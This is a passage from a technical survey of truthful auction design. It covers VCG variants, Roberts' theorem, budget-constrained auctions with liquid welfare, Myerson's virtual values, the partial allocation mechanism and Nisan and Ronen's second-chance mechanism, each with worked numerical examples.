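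Selling all the items as one package is maximal-in-range, since $R$ contains just the $n$ allocations that give everything to one buyer. Nisan and Ronen (2011), in *Computationally Feasible VCG Mechanisms*, describe an algorithm that gives a single item to the second-highest bidder and uses the VCG payment formula. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol value the item at \$2 million, \$1.7 million and \$1 million. If they are honest, Bob wins and pays \$1 million. Alice would do better to report \$1.5 million, because she would then win and pay \$1 million. The algorithm is not maximal-in-range, because its range includes giving the item to each of the three bidders, but it doesn't choose the best of these outcomes.

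Nisan and Ronen prove that this kind of failure is almost unavoidable. If an allocation algorithm for combinatorial auctions is truthful with VCG payments, it must be maximal-in-range, except possibly where two allocations tie. To prove this, they take any reports $v$ and let $y$ be the best allocation in the algorithm's range. Because $y$ is in the range, the algorithm chooses it for some reports $w$.

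1. Start from $w$ and change the buyers' reports one at a time. Each buyer's new report puts an enormous value on every bundle that contains their share of $y$, and otherwise agrees with $v$. The algorithm must keep choosing $y$, or some buyer could gain by misreporting.
2. Then change the reports to $v$, again one buyer at a time. At every step, $y$ is still the best allocation in the range. If the algorithm stopped choosing it, the buyer whose report had just changed could restore it by claiming the enormous value again, and would gain, because VCG payments make each buyer's utility rise and fall with total welfare.
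3. The algorithm therefore chooses $y$ when the reports are $v$.

If a truthful mechanism of this kind isn't optimal, its range lacks some allocation that matters. When each buyer wants only the bundle they would get in that allocation, at least one buyer will be denied an item that nobody else wants. Nisan and Ronen call such mechanisms unreasonable. They expect that most natural heuristics, such as assigning items greedily, would not behave this way, so adding VCG payments could not make those heuristics truthful.

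The same distinction applies to approximation by rounding. Dobzinski and Nisan point out in *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms* (2006) that a designer selling many identical units can simplify the problem by rounding either quantities or values. Rounding quantities, so that buyers can receive only multiples of 100 units, keeps truth-telling optimal because it only restricts the range. Rounding values can make lying profitable. Suppose two buyers value one item at 19 and 12, and the mechanism rounds reports down to a multiple of 10 before running VCG. Both reports become 10. If the tie goes to the second buyer, the first can report 20 instead, win, and pay 10 for an item worth 19.

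### Weights on buyers and constants on outcomes

A designer can also favour some buyers or some outcomes. An affine maximiser gives each buyer $i$ a weight $w_i>0$ and each allocation $X$ a constant $c(X)$, both fixed in advance, and chooses

$$A\in\arg\max_{X\in R}\ \Big(\sum_i w_i v_i(X_i)+c(X)\Big).$$

The corresponding payment is

$$p_i=\frac1{w_i}\left[\max_{X\in R}\Big(\sum_{j\neq i}w_jv_j(X_j)+c(X)\Big)-\sum_{j\neq i}w_jv_j(A_j)-c(A)\right].$$

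With this payment, $w_i$ times buyer $i$'s utility equals the weighted total that the mechanism maximises, minus a term that buyer $i$ cannot influence. Reporting truthfully is therefore optimal, as under ordinary VCG. Payments are never negative, and a truthful buyer never ends up with negative utility.

For example, suppose one item is for sale. The first buyer has weight 2 and values it at 6, and the second has weight 1 and values it at 10. The weighted values are 12 and 10, so the first buyer wins. The second buyer's weighted loss is 10, which the mechanism divides by the winner's weight, so the first buyer pays 5. The first buyer would have won at the same price with any report above 5. The second buyer could win only by reporting more than 12, and would then pay 12 for an item worth 10.

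Here the transformed valuation is $v_i'=w_iv_i$, which is like measuring the first buyer's value in half-dollars. Dividing by the weight converts the payment back into dollars. Without this division, the first buyer would pay 10 for an item they value at 6.

A constant works like the report of an extra participant whom the designer controls. For example, if the outcome in which the item stays unsold has a constant of 8 and every other constant is zero, the seller has a reserve price of 8. If two buyers value the item at 10 and 6, the first wins and pays 8. If their values are 7 and 6, the seller keeps the item.

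Weights and constants can raise revenue or favour particular buyers, but they do not improve the worst-case welfare guarantee. Qiu and Weinberg show this for submodular, XOS, subadditive and general monotone valuations. If an affine maximiser achieves an approximation ratio for all valuations in one of these classes, maximising unweighted welfare over the same range achieves it too, with no more communication.

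The payment formula divides by each person's weight, so it fails when a weight is zero. *Truthful Implementation and Preference Aggregation in Restricted Domains* (Carbajal, McLennan and Tourky, 2012) gives an example with two people. The rule always chooses one of the first person's favourite outcomes, and breaks ties by choosing the one that the second person likes least. This maximises a weighted sum in which the second person has weight zero, but no payments can make it truthful, because the second person benefits from claiming to dislike the outcome they prefer. Breaking ties with another rule that is truthful for the people with zero weight fixes the problem.

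### Roberts' theorem

So far there are three safe changes to VCG: restricting the range, weighting the buyers and adding constants to outcomes. In 1979, Roberts proved that under certain conditions there are no others. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) states the theorem as follows. Suppose that

- the set of outcomes is finite and has at least three members,
- each participant may attach any value to any outcome, and
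- the rule can reach every outcome.

Then every deterministic truthful rule is an affine maximiser, with non-negative weights that are not all zero. If the rule can select only some of the outcomes, the theorem applies to those, provided there are at least three.

In such a setting, transformations such as capping a buyer's value at their budget or replacing it with a "virtual" value cannot keep truth-telling optimal in general, whatever payments the designer chooses, because the mechanism then does not maximise a weighted sum of the true values.

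With only two outcomes, many other rules are truthful. Suppose three residents vote on whether to build a bridge, the majority decides, and nobody pays. A resident's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and voting honestly then gives the resident the outcome they prefer. But majority voting isn't an affine maximiser. If two residents would each gain 1 from the bridge, the town builds it however much the third would lose, so an affine maximiser would have to give the third resident zero weight. The same argument applies to each of the others, and the weights can't all be zero. Carbajal and colleagues show that a two-outcome rule is truthful for suitable payments exactly when the others' reports set a cutoff for how strongly each person must prefer one outcome to get it.

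### Why the theorem does not settle auctions

Roberts' theorem assumes that a participant could have any valuation over complete allocations, including one that depends on what other people receive. In an auction, a buyer cares only about their own bundle, and extra items never make it worth less. *No truthful mechanism can be better than n approximate* (2017) gives buyers' indifference to what others receive as a classic reason why truthful mechanisms other than VCG may exist.

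An auction of one item among three buyers shows that, under these restrictions, a truthful mechanism need not be an affine maximiser. The mechanism squares the first buyer's value, leaves the other two unchanged, and gives the item to the buyer with the highest result. The winner pays the lowest value that would still have won. With values of 3, 8 and 5, the first buyer wins, because 9 exceeds 8, and pays $\sqrt8\approx2.83$. The rule is truthful because each buyer faces a price that depends only on the others' reports. It can also reach at least three outcomes, but it isn't an affine maximiser because the boundary between winning and losing is curved.

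Even limiting the size of values may invalidate the theorem. In an example from *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality* (2010), two people choose among outcomes $a$, $b$ and $c$, and all their values lie between 0 and 1. The rule adds up the values for each outcome, subtracts 1.5 from the total for $a$, and chooses the outcome with the largest total. The exception is that it chooses $c$ whenever the first person prefers $c$ to $b$ by at least 0.5 and the second prefers $b$ to $c$ by at least 0.5.

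Suppose the first person values $b$ at 0.2 and $c$ at 0.8, and the second values them at 0.9 and 0.2. Outcome $b$ has the larger total, 1.1 against 1.0, but the exception applies, so the rule chooses $c$. The second person can't obtain $b$ by lying. For $b$ to have the larger total, they would have to claim to prefer it by more than 0.6, which triggers the exception again. Suitable payments make the rule truthful for both people, even though it isn't an affine maximiser.

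Lin and Tran (2017) write in *Two-player incentive compatible outcome functions are affine maximizers* that few settings are known in which every truthful rule is an affine maximiser. They study cases where each participant has a finite list of possible valuations. They prove that any truthful two-person rule becomes an affine maximiser if one person's list is replaced with a suitable new one. With three people, this can fail even when everyone's list can be replaced, with the restriction that the new lists leave the first person's set of truthful rules unchanged. Carbajal and colleagues extend Roberts' theorem to continuous valuations over infinite sets of outcomes, such as the possible sizes of a public project.

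The closest general result for combinatorial auctions is in Lavi, Mu'alem and Nisan's *Towards a characterization of truthful combinatorial auctions*. They show that truthful mechanisms must be "almost" affine maximisers if they also satisfy some further conditions, which Qiu and Weinberg describe as four natural properties. Truthfulness alone does not imply these conditions.

More is known about auctions in which two bidders must receive all the items between them. Each bidder's bundle then determines the other's, so a bidder's value for a bundle is also a value for the whole allocation. Dobzinski (2018) uses this in *A Note on the Power of Truthful Approximation Mechanisms* to construct a sale of identical units in which every truthful rule with at least three outcomes is an affine maximiser. Each bidder's value rises with the number of units, except at one particular quantity, where it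 may take any level. If the mechanism's range omits any split of the units, the bidders may value only that split, so the mechanism has no finite approximation ratio.

When units may stay unsold, truthful auctions outside the affine family can come close to the best welfare. In *Multi-Unit Auctions*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2010) construct such auctions, which they call Triage auctions, for two bidders and any number of identical units. These auctions resemble VCG but adjust a bidder's prices when a single unit gives the other bidder almost all of their value for the whole supply, or when all the units but one give the other bidder very little of it.

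Take two units. Alice wants both or nothing, at 10, and Bob wants only one, at 9. Under VCG, Alice gets both and pays 9. In a Triage auction with both of its thresholds set at 0.8, the prices change as follows:

| | VCG price | Triage price |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for Bob | 10 | 8 |
| Two units for Alice | 9 | 11.25 |

Bob buys one unit, Alice buys nothing, and the other unit stays unsold. Welfare is 9 instead of 10, a ratio of about 1.11. This auction guarantees a ratio of at most 1.25 for all valuations, and thresholds closer to 1 can bring that bound arbitrarily close to 1.

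For two units and two bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan also prove a partial counterpart to Roberts' theorem. Every truthful auction with an approximation ratio below 2 is a Triage auction if multiplying all valuations by the same factor doesn't change its allocation. They believe this condition is unnecessary but could not remove it.

A full classification of truthful combinatorial auctions may not be feasible. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, write that earlier work has taken this approach about as far as it can go, because "bizarre" truthful mechanisms exist. They instead study the menu that a truthful auction offers each bidder, which lists a price for every bundle and depends only on the other bidders' reports. If finding a bidder's menu takes a lot of communication, so does running the auction. They use this to prove a lower bound for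 three bidders whose valuations are either subadditive or give value only to bundles containing one particular set of items. Any deterministic truthful auction with an approximation ratio below about 2.73 needs communication exponential in the number of items, while a protocol that ignores incentives achieves a ratio of 2 with far less communication.

Designers have found little use for the extra freedom. Qiu and Weinberg report that no deterministic truthful combinatorial auction with modest communication has ever had a better approximation guarantee than the best maximal-in-range mechanism known at the time. Some researchers conjecture that none can. Qiu and Weinberg confirm this, up to constant factors, for auctions in which bidders are asked only what particular bundles are worth to them, but the conjecture remains open when bidders may communicate in any way.

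## Transformations that change the value itself: budgets, virtual values and logarithms

A cap on the quantity a buyer can use passes the outcome-map test, because the seller can deliver the capped quantity. Other transformations change only the money value, such as capping each value at the buyer's budget or taking its logarithm. The seller still delivers the original item, which is worth as much to the buyer as before, so VCG runs on numbers that no longer describe the buyer's interests. Buyers can then usually gain by lying, unless the designer also changes how they pay or lets them choose for themselves.

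### Budgets and liquid welfare

If buyer $i$ has a budget $B_i$, the buyer's utility is still value minus payment when the payment is at most $B_i$, but $-\infty$ when the payment is higher. Budgets are public if the seller knows them and private if the buyers must report them.

When buyers have budgets, truthful mechanisms cannot approximate social welfare well. *Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets* (Dobzinski and Paes Leme, 2013) shows this for $n$ buyers who share one divisible good and each have a budget of 1. Suppose a truthful, individually rational mechanism has an approximation ratio of $\alpha$. If one buyer's value is far above all the others, that buyer must get at least about $1/\alpha$ of the good. A buyer with a large value could therefore report an enormous one, get this share and pay at most 1, so the mechanism must give almost as much for an honest report. When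 all $n$ values are large, every buyer must get about $1/\alpha$. The shares cannot add up to more than 1, so $\alpha$ is at least $n$. Giving the whole good to a random buyer for free achieves a ratio of $n$.

Dobzinski and Paes Leme propose a different objective, liquid welfare, which counts each buyer's value only up to their budget:

$$\sum_i \min\{v_i(A_i),B_i\}.$$

Liquid welfare is the most revenue that a seller who knew every value and budget could collect from the allocation. *Simple combinatorial auctions with budget constraints* (Voudouris, 2020) shows how it differs from social welfare, using an example with one item and two buyers. The first buyer values the item at 100 but has a budget of 1, and the second has a value and budget of 2. The second buyer can always outbid the first, so an auction yields social welfare of 2 when 100 was possible. Its liquid welfare, also 2, is the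 best possible, since giving the item to the first buyer would yield only 1.

Liquid welfare favours buyers with money. Dobzinski and Paes Leme consider this reasonable for internet advertising, but "morally repugnant" for hospital beds.

### Where capping values at budgets works

The obvious mechanism for liquid welfare caps each buyer's values at the buyer's budget and then runs VCG. Le (2018), in *Pareto optimal budgeted combinatorial auctions*, calls this mechanism "truncation VCG". With one item, the buyer with the highest capped value wins and pays the second-highest capped value.

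If the best rival's capped value is 4, a buyer wins when their value and budget both exceed 4. These are exactly the cases in which the buyer wants the item at a price of 4 and can afford it. The same reasoning applies whenever each buyer simply wins or loses, even if there are many items. In an example from Le, each buyer wants one particular bundle:

| | Wants | Value | Budget | Capped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
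| Buyer 1 | A | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Buyer 2 | B | 6 | unlimited | 6 |
| Buyer 3 | A and B together | 10 | 5 | 5 |

Ordinary VCG gives A to buyer 1 and B to buyer 2, but charges buyer 1 $10-6=4$, which exceeds buyer 1's budget. Truncation VCG chooses the same allocation, but charges buyer 1 nothing and buyer 2 $5-3=2$. Its payments never exceed a buyer's budget, because VCG never charges a buyer more than the value it uses for that buyer's allocation, and truncation caps that value at the budget.

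When budgets are private, a tie can give a buyer a reason to misreport their budget. Lu and Xiao (2014), in *Improved Efficiency Guarantees in Auctions with Budgets*, consider two buyers who both value an item at 2 and have a budget of 1. The buyer who loses the tie could report a budget of 1.5, win, pay 1 and gain 1. Lu and Xiao fix this by charging the winner slightly more than the second-highest capped value, and leaving the item unsold if the highest capped value is below that price.

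Le accepts the exception because exact ties have probability zero when values and budgets vary continuously. He proves that, apart from ties, truncation VCG is the only mechanism for such buyers that is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no other outcome would make a buyer or the seller better off without making someone else worse off.

### Where it fails

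Once a buyer can receive different amounts or different items, capping can make lying profitable. Dobzinski and Paes Leme give an example with one divisible good and three buyers. Their values per unit are $v$, 1 and 2, and their budgets are 1, 1/4 and 1. To maximise liquid welfare, the seller serves the buyers in decreasing order of value per unit, giving each just enough to bring their value up to their budget, until the good runs out.

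| First buyer's value per unit | First buyer's share | Second buyer's share | Third buyer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 1.5 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

If the first buyer truthfully reports a value of 4, they get a quarter of the good, which is enough to reach their budget. They pay nothing for it, because the other two buyers reach their budgets with the rest, so their utility is 1. If they report 1.5 instead, they get half the good and pay 1/4, the loss to the second buyer. Half the good is actually worth 2 to the first buyer, so lying raises their utility to 1.75.

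The designer could instead cap each buyer's value for the whole good at their budget and treat smaller shares as worth proportionally less. This is truthful, because it amounts to a single-item auction, but it can perform badly. Suppose one buyer has a value and budget of 2, and 100 others each have a value of 1,000 and a budget of 1. The first buyer wins the whole good, and liquid welfare is 2. If each of the others got a thousandth of the good and the first buyer got the rest, liquid welfare would be 101.8.

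In both the 2013 version of their paper and the one published in 2014, Dobzinski and Paes Leme also claim that truncation VCG is truthful in matching markets, where each of $n$ buyers receives exactly one of $n$ items. This claim is false, as a market with three buyers shows. The first buyer has a budget of 5, and the third item is worthless to everyone:

| | First item | Second item | Third item |
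|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, true value | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Buyer 1, capped value | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Buyer 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Buyer 3 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |

If all reports are honest, buyer 1 gets the second item, because $5+4$ exceeds $5+3.5$, and pays 3.5 for a utility of 5.5. If buyer 1 instead reports 0 for the second item, the best total is $5+3.5$, and buyer 1 gets the first item for 4, with a utility of 6. Buyer 1 lies only about values, so the lie works even if the seller knows the budget.

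The cause is that capping erases how much a buyer prefers one bundle to another, as Le points out for buyers interested in several bundles. Buyer 1's values of 10 and 9 both become 5. In Le's example, a buyer with a budget of 3 values item B at 3 and the pair A and B at 9, while a rival values any bundle at 2. If both are honest, the first buyer gets B for free and has a utility of 3. By claiming to want only the pair, the first buyer gets both items for 2 and has a utility of 7.

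Le shows how to repair the mechanism when only one buyer is interested in several bundles. The seller uses the rivals' capped values to set that buyer's prices, then gives the buyer the bundle they like best among those they can afford, judged by their uncapped values. In the matching example, buyer 1 faces prices of 4 and 3.5 and gets the first item, so buyer 1 no longer has any reason to lie. Buyer 3 gets the second item, and liquid welfare falls from 9 to 8.5.

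No such repair works for all valuations if a second buyer is also interested in several bundles. Le proves that no mechanism can then be truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal, even if exceptions of probability zero are allowed. His proof uses these valuations:

| | A | B | Both | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 15 | 10 | 25 | unlimited |
| Buyer 2 | 30 | 11 | 41 | 12 |
| Buyer 3 | 7 | 0 | 7 | unlimited |

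Buyer 2 faces prices of 15 for A, 10 for B and 25 for both, and can afford only B, so buyer 1 must get A. But buyer 1 could have won A alone with any bid above 12, or B alone with any bid above 5. At those prices, buyer 1 gets a utility of 3 from A and 5 from B, and so would lie to get B.

### Myerson's lemma

For buyers whose private information is a single number, there is a simple test of whether any payments can make an allocation rule truthful. Keep the other reports fixed, and let $x(v)$ be what a buyer gets by reporting a value of $v$ per unit. This can be a share of a good, a probability of winning, or just 0 or 1. Myerson's lemma states that suitable payments exist exactly when $x(v)$ never falls as $v$ rises. If a report of 0 costs nothing, the payments must be

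$$p(v)=v\,x(v)-\int_0^v x(u)\,du.$$

To see why $x$ cannot fall, take two possible values $v>w$. Neither type of buyer may gain by imitating the other:

$$v\,x(v)-p(v)\ge v\,x(w)-p(w),\qquad w\,x(w)-p(w)\ge w\,x(v)-p(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves $(v-w)(x(v)-x(w))\ge 0$, so $x(v)\ge x(w)$. In the example with a divisible good, the allocation that maximizes liquid welfare reduces the first buyer's share from 1/2 to 1/4 as their value rises from 1.5 to 4, so no payments can make it truthful.

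Conversely, suppose $x$ never falls and the payments follow the formula. An honest buyer's utility is then $\int_0^v x(u)\,du$, and reporting $w$ instead lowers it by

$$\int_w^v \big(x(u)-x(w)\big)\,du.$$

This loss is never negative. If $w$ is below $v$, the integrand is at least zero. If $w$ is above $v$, the integrand is at most zero, but the limits of integration are reversed, so the integral is still at least zero.

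When a buyer either wins or loses, $x$ jumps from 0 to 1 at some threshold $t$, and the formula gives $p=v-(v-t)=t$, so the winner pays the lowest report that would still have won. A designer can therefore transform such a buyer's value in any way that preserves its order, choose the winner by the transformed values, and charge the threshold converted back to the original scale.

### Auctions with a liquid welfare guarantee

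No truthful auction can always maximise liquid welfare, so designers look for monotone rules that come close. One is Dobzinski and Paes Leme's uniform price auction, which sells a divisible good when budgets are public and each buyer's value is proportional to their share. It allocates the good as if every buyer faced the price where demand equals supply, and those whose values exceed that price spent their whole budgets. Buyers actually pay the amounts given by Myerson's formula.

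Consider the same three buyers again. When the first buyer's value is 4, the market clears at a price of 2, and the first and third buyers get half each. If the first buyer reports some $u$ between 1 and 2, the market clears at $u$. The third buyer can then afford $1/u$ of the good and the first buyer gets the remaining $1-1/u$. Below 1, the first buyer gets nothing. At the values 0.5, 1.5 and 4, the share is therefore 0, 1/3 and 1/2, which is monotone. With a value of 4, the first buyer pays

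$$4\cdot\tfrac12-\int_1^2\Big(1-\frac1u\Big)du-\int_2^4\tfrac12\,du=\ln 2\approx 0.69.$$

This is less than 1, the cost of half the good at the market price. Liquid welfare is 2, compared with a maximum of 2.25.

The auction's ratio is at most 2. The ratio is close to 2 when one buyer has a value of 1 and an unlimited budget, and another has a very large value and a budget of 1. The second buyer gets the whole good, although a tiny share would have been worth their whole budget to them. Lu and Xiao reduce the ratio to about 1.618 by charging a higher price per unit to buyers who want to spend their whole budget. A buyer with a high value and a small budget still spends all of it but gets less of the good.

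No truthful auction achieves a ratio below 4/3 in this setting. Dobzinski and Paes Leme prove this with two buyers who each have a budget of 1. If both have a very high value $\alpha$, one of them gets at most half the good. By Myerson's lemma, that buyer still gets at most half if their value drops to 1. Liquid welfare is then at most $1/2+1$, while the best allocation yields $2-1/\alpha$, which approaches 2 as $\alpha$ grows.

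Private budgets are harder to handle. Lu and Xiao give a universally truthful auction with a ratio of 34 for any valuations of a divisible good. Part of the auction splits the buyers randomly into two groups and sets each group's price using the greatest liquid welfare possible in the other, so a buyer can affect only the prices that other people pay. If budgets depend on the allocation, the limits can be stricter. In *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets* (2025), each buyer's budget grows with what the other buyer wins, and no truthful mechanism can achieve a ratio below 2.

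For auctions of several different items, Fotakis, Lotidis and Podimata (2018), in *A Bridge between Liquid and Social Welfare in Combinatorial Auctions*, start from mechanisms that post a price for each item and let the buyers choose in turn. Capping a submodular or XOS valuation at a budget leaves it in the same class, but running these mechanisms on the capped valuations can choose the wrong item for a buyer. Suppose a buyer with a budget of 2 values item a at 10, item b at 2 and both together at 10, and the prices are 2 for a and 1 for b. All three capped values are 2, so the mechanism would pick b, the cheaper item, which gives the buyer a utility of 1, although she would prefer a, which gives her a utility of 8.

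Fotakis and colleagues therefore give each buyer the bundle $S$ that maximises their true utility among the bundles they can afford. The buyer's own report doesn't affect the prices, so honesty is optimal. The approximation guarantee survives, up to a constant factor, partly because liquid value still satisfies

$$\min\{v(S),B\}\ \ge\ \min\{v(T),B\}-p(T)$$

for every other available bundle $T$ with price $p(T)$. If $T$ costs more than the budget, the right side is negative. If the buyer could afford $T$, then either $v(S)$ is at least $B$, so the left side is as large as possible, or the inequality follows from the buyer's preference for $S$.

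For $m$ items and XOS valuations, this yields universally truthful mechanisms whose approximation ratio grows no faster than $\sqrt{\log m}$. The ratio is constant if the seller knows the distributions the valuations are drawn from, or if buyers compete enough that removing a random half of them barely reduces the maximum liquid welfare.

Some researchers give up truthfulness and study strategic bidding in simple auctions. Voudouris considers auctions that sell each item separately to its highest bidder. If valuations are subadditive and no one bids beyond their value or budget, any equilibrium without randomised bids has a liquid welfare ratio of at most 2. Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026), in *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, study coarse correlated equilibria, a broader class that includes the long-run behaviour of many automated bidding programs. They require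 only that each buyer's average payment stay within budget. For separate first-price auctions, the worst-case ratio is about 2.19 with XOS valuations and at most 3 with subadditive ones. These guarantees depend on buyers reaching an equilibrium, whereas a truthful mechanism's guarantee requires only that buyers report honestly.

### Virtual values

A seller who wants revenue may know how buyers' values are distributed, though not the values themselves. Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a buyer's value is at most $v$, and let $f$ be its density. The buyer's virtual value is

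$$\varphi(v)=v-\frac{1-F(v)}{f(v)}.$$

Roger Myerson proved in 1981 that if buyers' values are independent and a report of 0 costs nothing, a truthful auction's expected revenue equals the expected total virtual value of the winners. This follows from averaging the payment formula over a buyer's possible values and changing the order of integration:

$$\int p(v)f(v)\,dv=\int x(v)\,\varphi(v)f(v)\,dv.$$

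The term subtracted from $v$ reflects the revenue the seller loses on higher-value buyers by selling to buyers with value $v$. The seller can collect up to $v$ from each of them, but must then charge everyone with a higher value less, because those buyers could otherwise pretend their value is $v$.

For values distributed uniformly between 0 and 1, $\varphi(v)=2v-1$. Suppose one item is for sale and two buyers report 0.8 and 0.6. Their virtual values are 0.6 and 0.2, so the first buyer wins. VCG on the virtual values gives an externality payment of 0.2, measured in virtual value. If the seller charged 0.2 as the price, a buyer with value 0.5 facing a rival who reports 0.6 could report 0.7, win and gain 0.3. By Myerson's lemma, the first buyer must instead pay the lowest report that would have won. This report solves $2r-1=0.2$, so the price is 0.6.

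The seller keeps the item if both virtual values are negative, which happens when both reports are below 0.5. The auction is therefore a second-price auction with a reserve price of 0.5. If the reports are 0.8 and 0.3, the winner pays 0.5. Expected revenue is 5/12, compared with 1/3 without the reserve.

When buyers' values have different distributions, the highest bidder may lose. Suppose the second buyer's value is instead uniform between 0 and 2, so their virtual value is $2v-2$. If the reports are 0.8 and 1.2, the virtual values are 0.6 and 0.4, so the first buyer wins and pays 0.7. The seller accepts this loss of welfare because favouring the buyer who is likely to have a lower value raises the threshold the other buyer must beat.

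In these uniform examples, the rule is an affine maximiser, with a weight of 2 for each buyer and a constant for each possible winner. Other distributions can make $\varphi$ curved, but threshold payments still keep the auction truthful as long as $\varphi$ never decreases. If $\varphi$ decreases somewhere, Myerson "irons" it by replacing it with a constant over a suitable range, which makes the allocation rule monotone.

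The method extends to several items if each buyer either wins or loses. The seller chooses the feasible set of winners with the greatest total virtual value, and each winner pays their threshold. When buyers can want several items, applying the method to each item separately may not maximize expected revenue. Suppose a single buyer values each of two items at 1 or 2, independently and with equal probability, and values the pair at the sum. The best separate prices give an expected revenue of 1 per item, or 2 in total. If the seller offers only the pair, at a price of 3, the buyer accepts with probability 3/4, and the expected revenue is 2.25.

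Yang Cai, Constantinos Daskalakis and Matthew Weinberg showed in 2012 that, for additive buyers, a revenue-maximising auction can still choose its allocation by maximising virtual welfare. But instead of using a simple formula for the virtual values, the designer must compute them, together with the payments, by solving an optimisation problem over the whole distribution of valuations, and may have to randomise among several sets of them. Honesty is then optimal only on average over the other buyers' valuations, which is a weaker guarantee than truthfulness.

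### VCG on logarithms

In 2013, Richard Cole, Vasilis Gkatzelis and Gagan Goel proposed the partial allocation mechanism for sharing divisible goods when payments may be unavailable, as when heirs divide an estate. It starts from the allocation $z$ that maximises the product of the participants' values, a common compromise between efficiency and fairness. Maximising a product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms, so $z$ is the allocation that VCG would choose if each participant's valuation were $\log v_i$.

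VCG would then charge participant $i$ the loss of the others, measured in logarithms. The mechanism collects this charge by discarding part of what the participant would have received. It works as follows:

1. Find the allocation $z$ with the greatest product of values.
2. For each participant $i$, find the greatest product the others could reach if $i$ were absent.
3. Let $f_i$ be the others' product in $z$ divided by this greatest product.
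4. Give participant $i$ the fraction $f_i$ of every good they receive in $z$, and discard the rest.

The externality payment in logarithms is exactly $-\log f_i$. The mechanism requires that halving a bundle halves its value, and likewise for any other fraction. The value that participant $i$ finally receives therefore satisfies

$$\log v_i(f_i z_i)=\log v_i(z_i)-(-\log f_i).$$

Honest reporting maximises the right side, which is the participant's VCG utility in the altered problem. Since the logarithm rises with value, honest reporting also maximises the participant's real value. The transformation preserves truthfulness because the mechanism changes the means of payment along with the valuations.

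Suppose two people share goods A and B. The first values them at 3 and 1, and the second at 1 and 3. The product of their values is greatest when each person gets the good they prefer. Without the first person, the second would get both goods, worth 4 instead of 3, so the first keeps 3/4 of A, worth 2.25. By symmetry, the second keeps 3/4 of B.

Without discarding, the first person could gain by reporting values of 1 for A and 2 for B. The product of the reported values would then be greatest if the first person got all of A and a quarter of B, which would raise their true value from 3 to 3.25. The partial allocation mechanism makes this lie unprofitable because the second person's value would fall to 2.25, so the first would keep only $2.25/4$ of their share, worth about 1.83.

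The discarding can be costly. If $n$ people with equal values share one good, each would get $1/n$ in $z$, or $1/(n-1)$ if one of the others were absent. Each person therefore keeps the fraction

$$\left(\frac{1/n}{1/(n-1)}\right)^{n-1}=\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n-1}$$

of their share. This is 1/2 for two people and about 0.387 for ten, and it approaches $1/e\approx0.368$ as $n$ grows. In this case the waste achieves nothing, because simply giving everyone $1/n$ of the good would also be truthful.

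This is also the worst case. For additive valuations, the proof compares $z$ with $z'$, the best allocation without participant $i$. Moving slightly from $z$ towards $z'$ cannot raise the sum of the logarithms, so the $n-1$ ratios $v_j(z'_j)/v_j(z_j)$ for the other participants add up to at most $n$. Their product is greatest when the ratios are equal, so it is at most $(n/(n-1))^{n-1}$. Since $f_i$ is 1 divided by this product, it is at least $(1-1/n)^{n-1}$, and everyone keeps at least $1/e$ of their value in $z$. No truthful mechanism can guarantee everyone more than half of that value.

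## Restricting the allocations so that the best one can be found

VCG needs the allocation with the greatest total value, but no known algorithm always finds it quickly when there are many items. If a designer uses a fast heuristic to choose the allocation and keeps the VCG payment formula, buyers could gain by lying.

Suppose items A and B are for sale. Buyer 1 wants both and values the pair at 10. Buyer 2 wants only A, buyer 3 wants only B, and each values that item at 9. A greedy algorithm serves the largest bid first, then the next largest that it can still satisfy. If everyone bids truthfully, it gives both items to buyer 1, for a welfare of 10, although giving A to buyer 2 and B to buyer 3 would achieve 18.

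If buyer 2 bids 11 instead, the algorithm gives A to buyer 2, B to buyer 3, and nothing to buyer 1. Without buyer 2, the others would have received a total value of 10. They now receive 9, so buyer 2 pays 1 for an item worth 9 and gains 8 by lying. The heuristic also violates individual rationality. When everyone is honest, buyer 1 pays 18 for a pair worth 10, because the algorithm would have found the allocation worth 18 if buyer 1 had not taken part.

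Buyer 2's lie raises both welfare and buyer 2's utility. Under VCG payments, a buyer gains from a lie exactly when it leads the algorithm to an allocation with higher welfare, measured by the buyer's true values and the others' reports. The buyer cannot be sure in advance that it will. If buyer 3 had bid 0, the same lie would have given buyer 2 an item worth 9 at a price of 10.

By the theorem of Nisan and Ronen described earlier, an algorithm with VCG payments is truthful only if it is maximal-in-range, except possibly at ties. The greedy algorithm is not maximal-in-range, because it produces the allocation worth 18 for some reports but not for the honest ones. The proof uses arbitrarily large values, and Nisan and Ronen leave open whether the theorem holds when values are bounded or the algorithm is randomised.

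They also prove a harsher result for mechanisms that buy instead of sell. Suppose a mechanism hires links to connect several points in a network, and only the links' owners know their costs. If it is truthful with VCG payments, it either always finds the cheapest set of links or sometimes chooses one that costs arbitrarily more. To see why, suppose it misses the cheapest set once. If one owner's links outside that set became more expensive, the mechanism would still have to miss the cheapest set, because otherwise the owner could have gained by claiming the higher costs from the start. Repeating this step for every owner makes all the alternatives as expensive as we like, while the cost of the cheapest set stays the same.

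### Letting buyers appeal

Nisan and Ronen propose a way to keep the heuristic. In their second-chance mechanism, each buyer reports a valuation and submits an appeal, which is a program that reads everyone's reports and suggests different ones to try. The mechanism works as follows:

1. Run the algorithm on the actual reports.
2. Run it again on the reports that each appeal suggests.
3. Choose the resulting allocation with the greatest total value under the actual reports.
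4. Calculate VCG payments from that allocation.

In the greedy example, buyer 2 can honestly report 9 and submit an appeal that raises the bid to 11. If buyer 3 bids 9, the mechanism compares totals of 10 and 18 and chooses the allocation worth 18. If buyer 3 bids 0, it compares 10 and 9 and keeps the allocation worth 10, so buyer 2 avoids the loss that the lie would have caused.

A second version, which is individually rational, also runs the algorithm once for each buyer with that buyer's report set to zero. These extra runs are enough to fix the greedy example, because the algorithm serves buyers 2 and 3 when buyer 1's report is zero.

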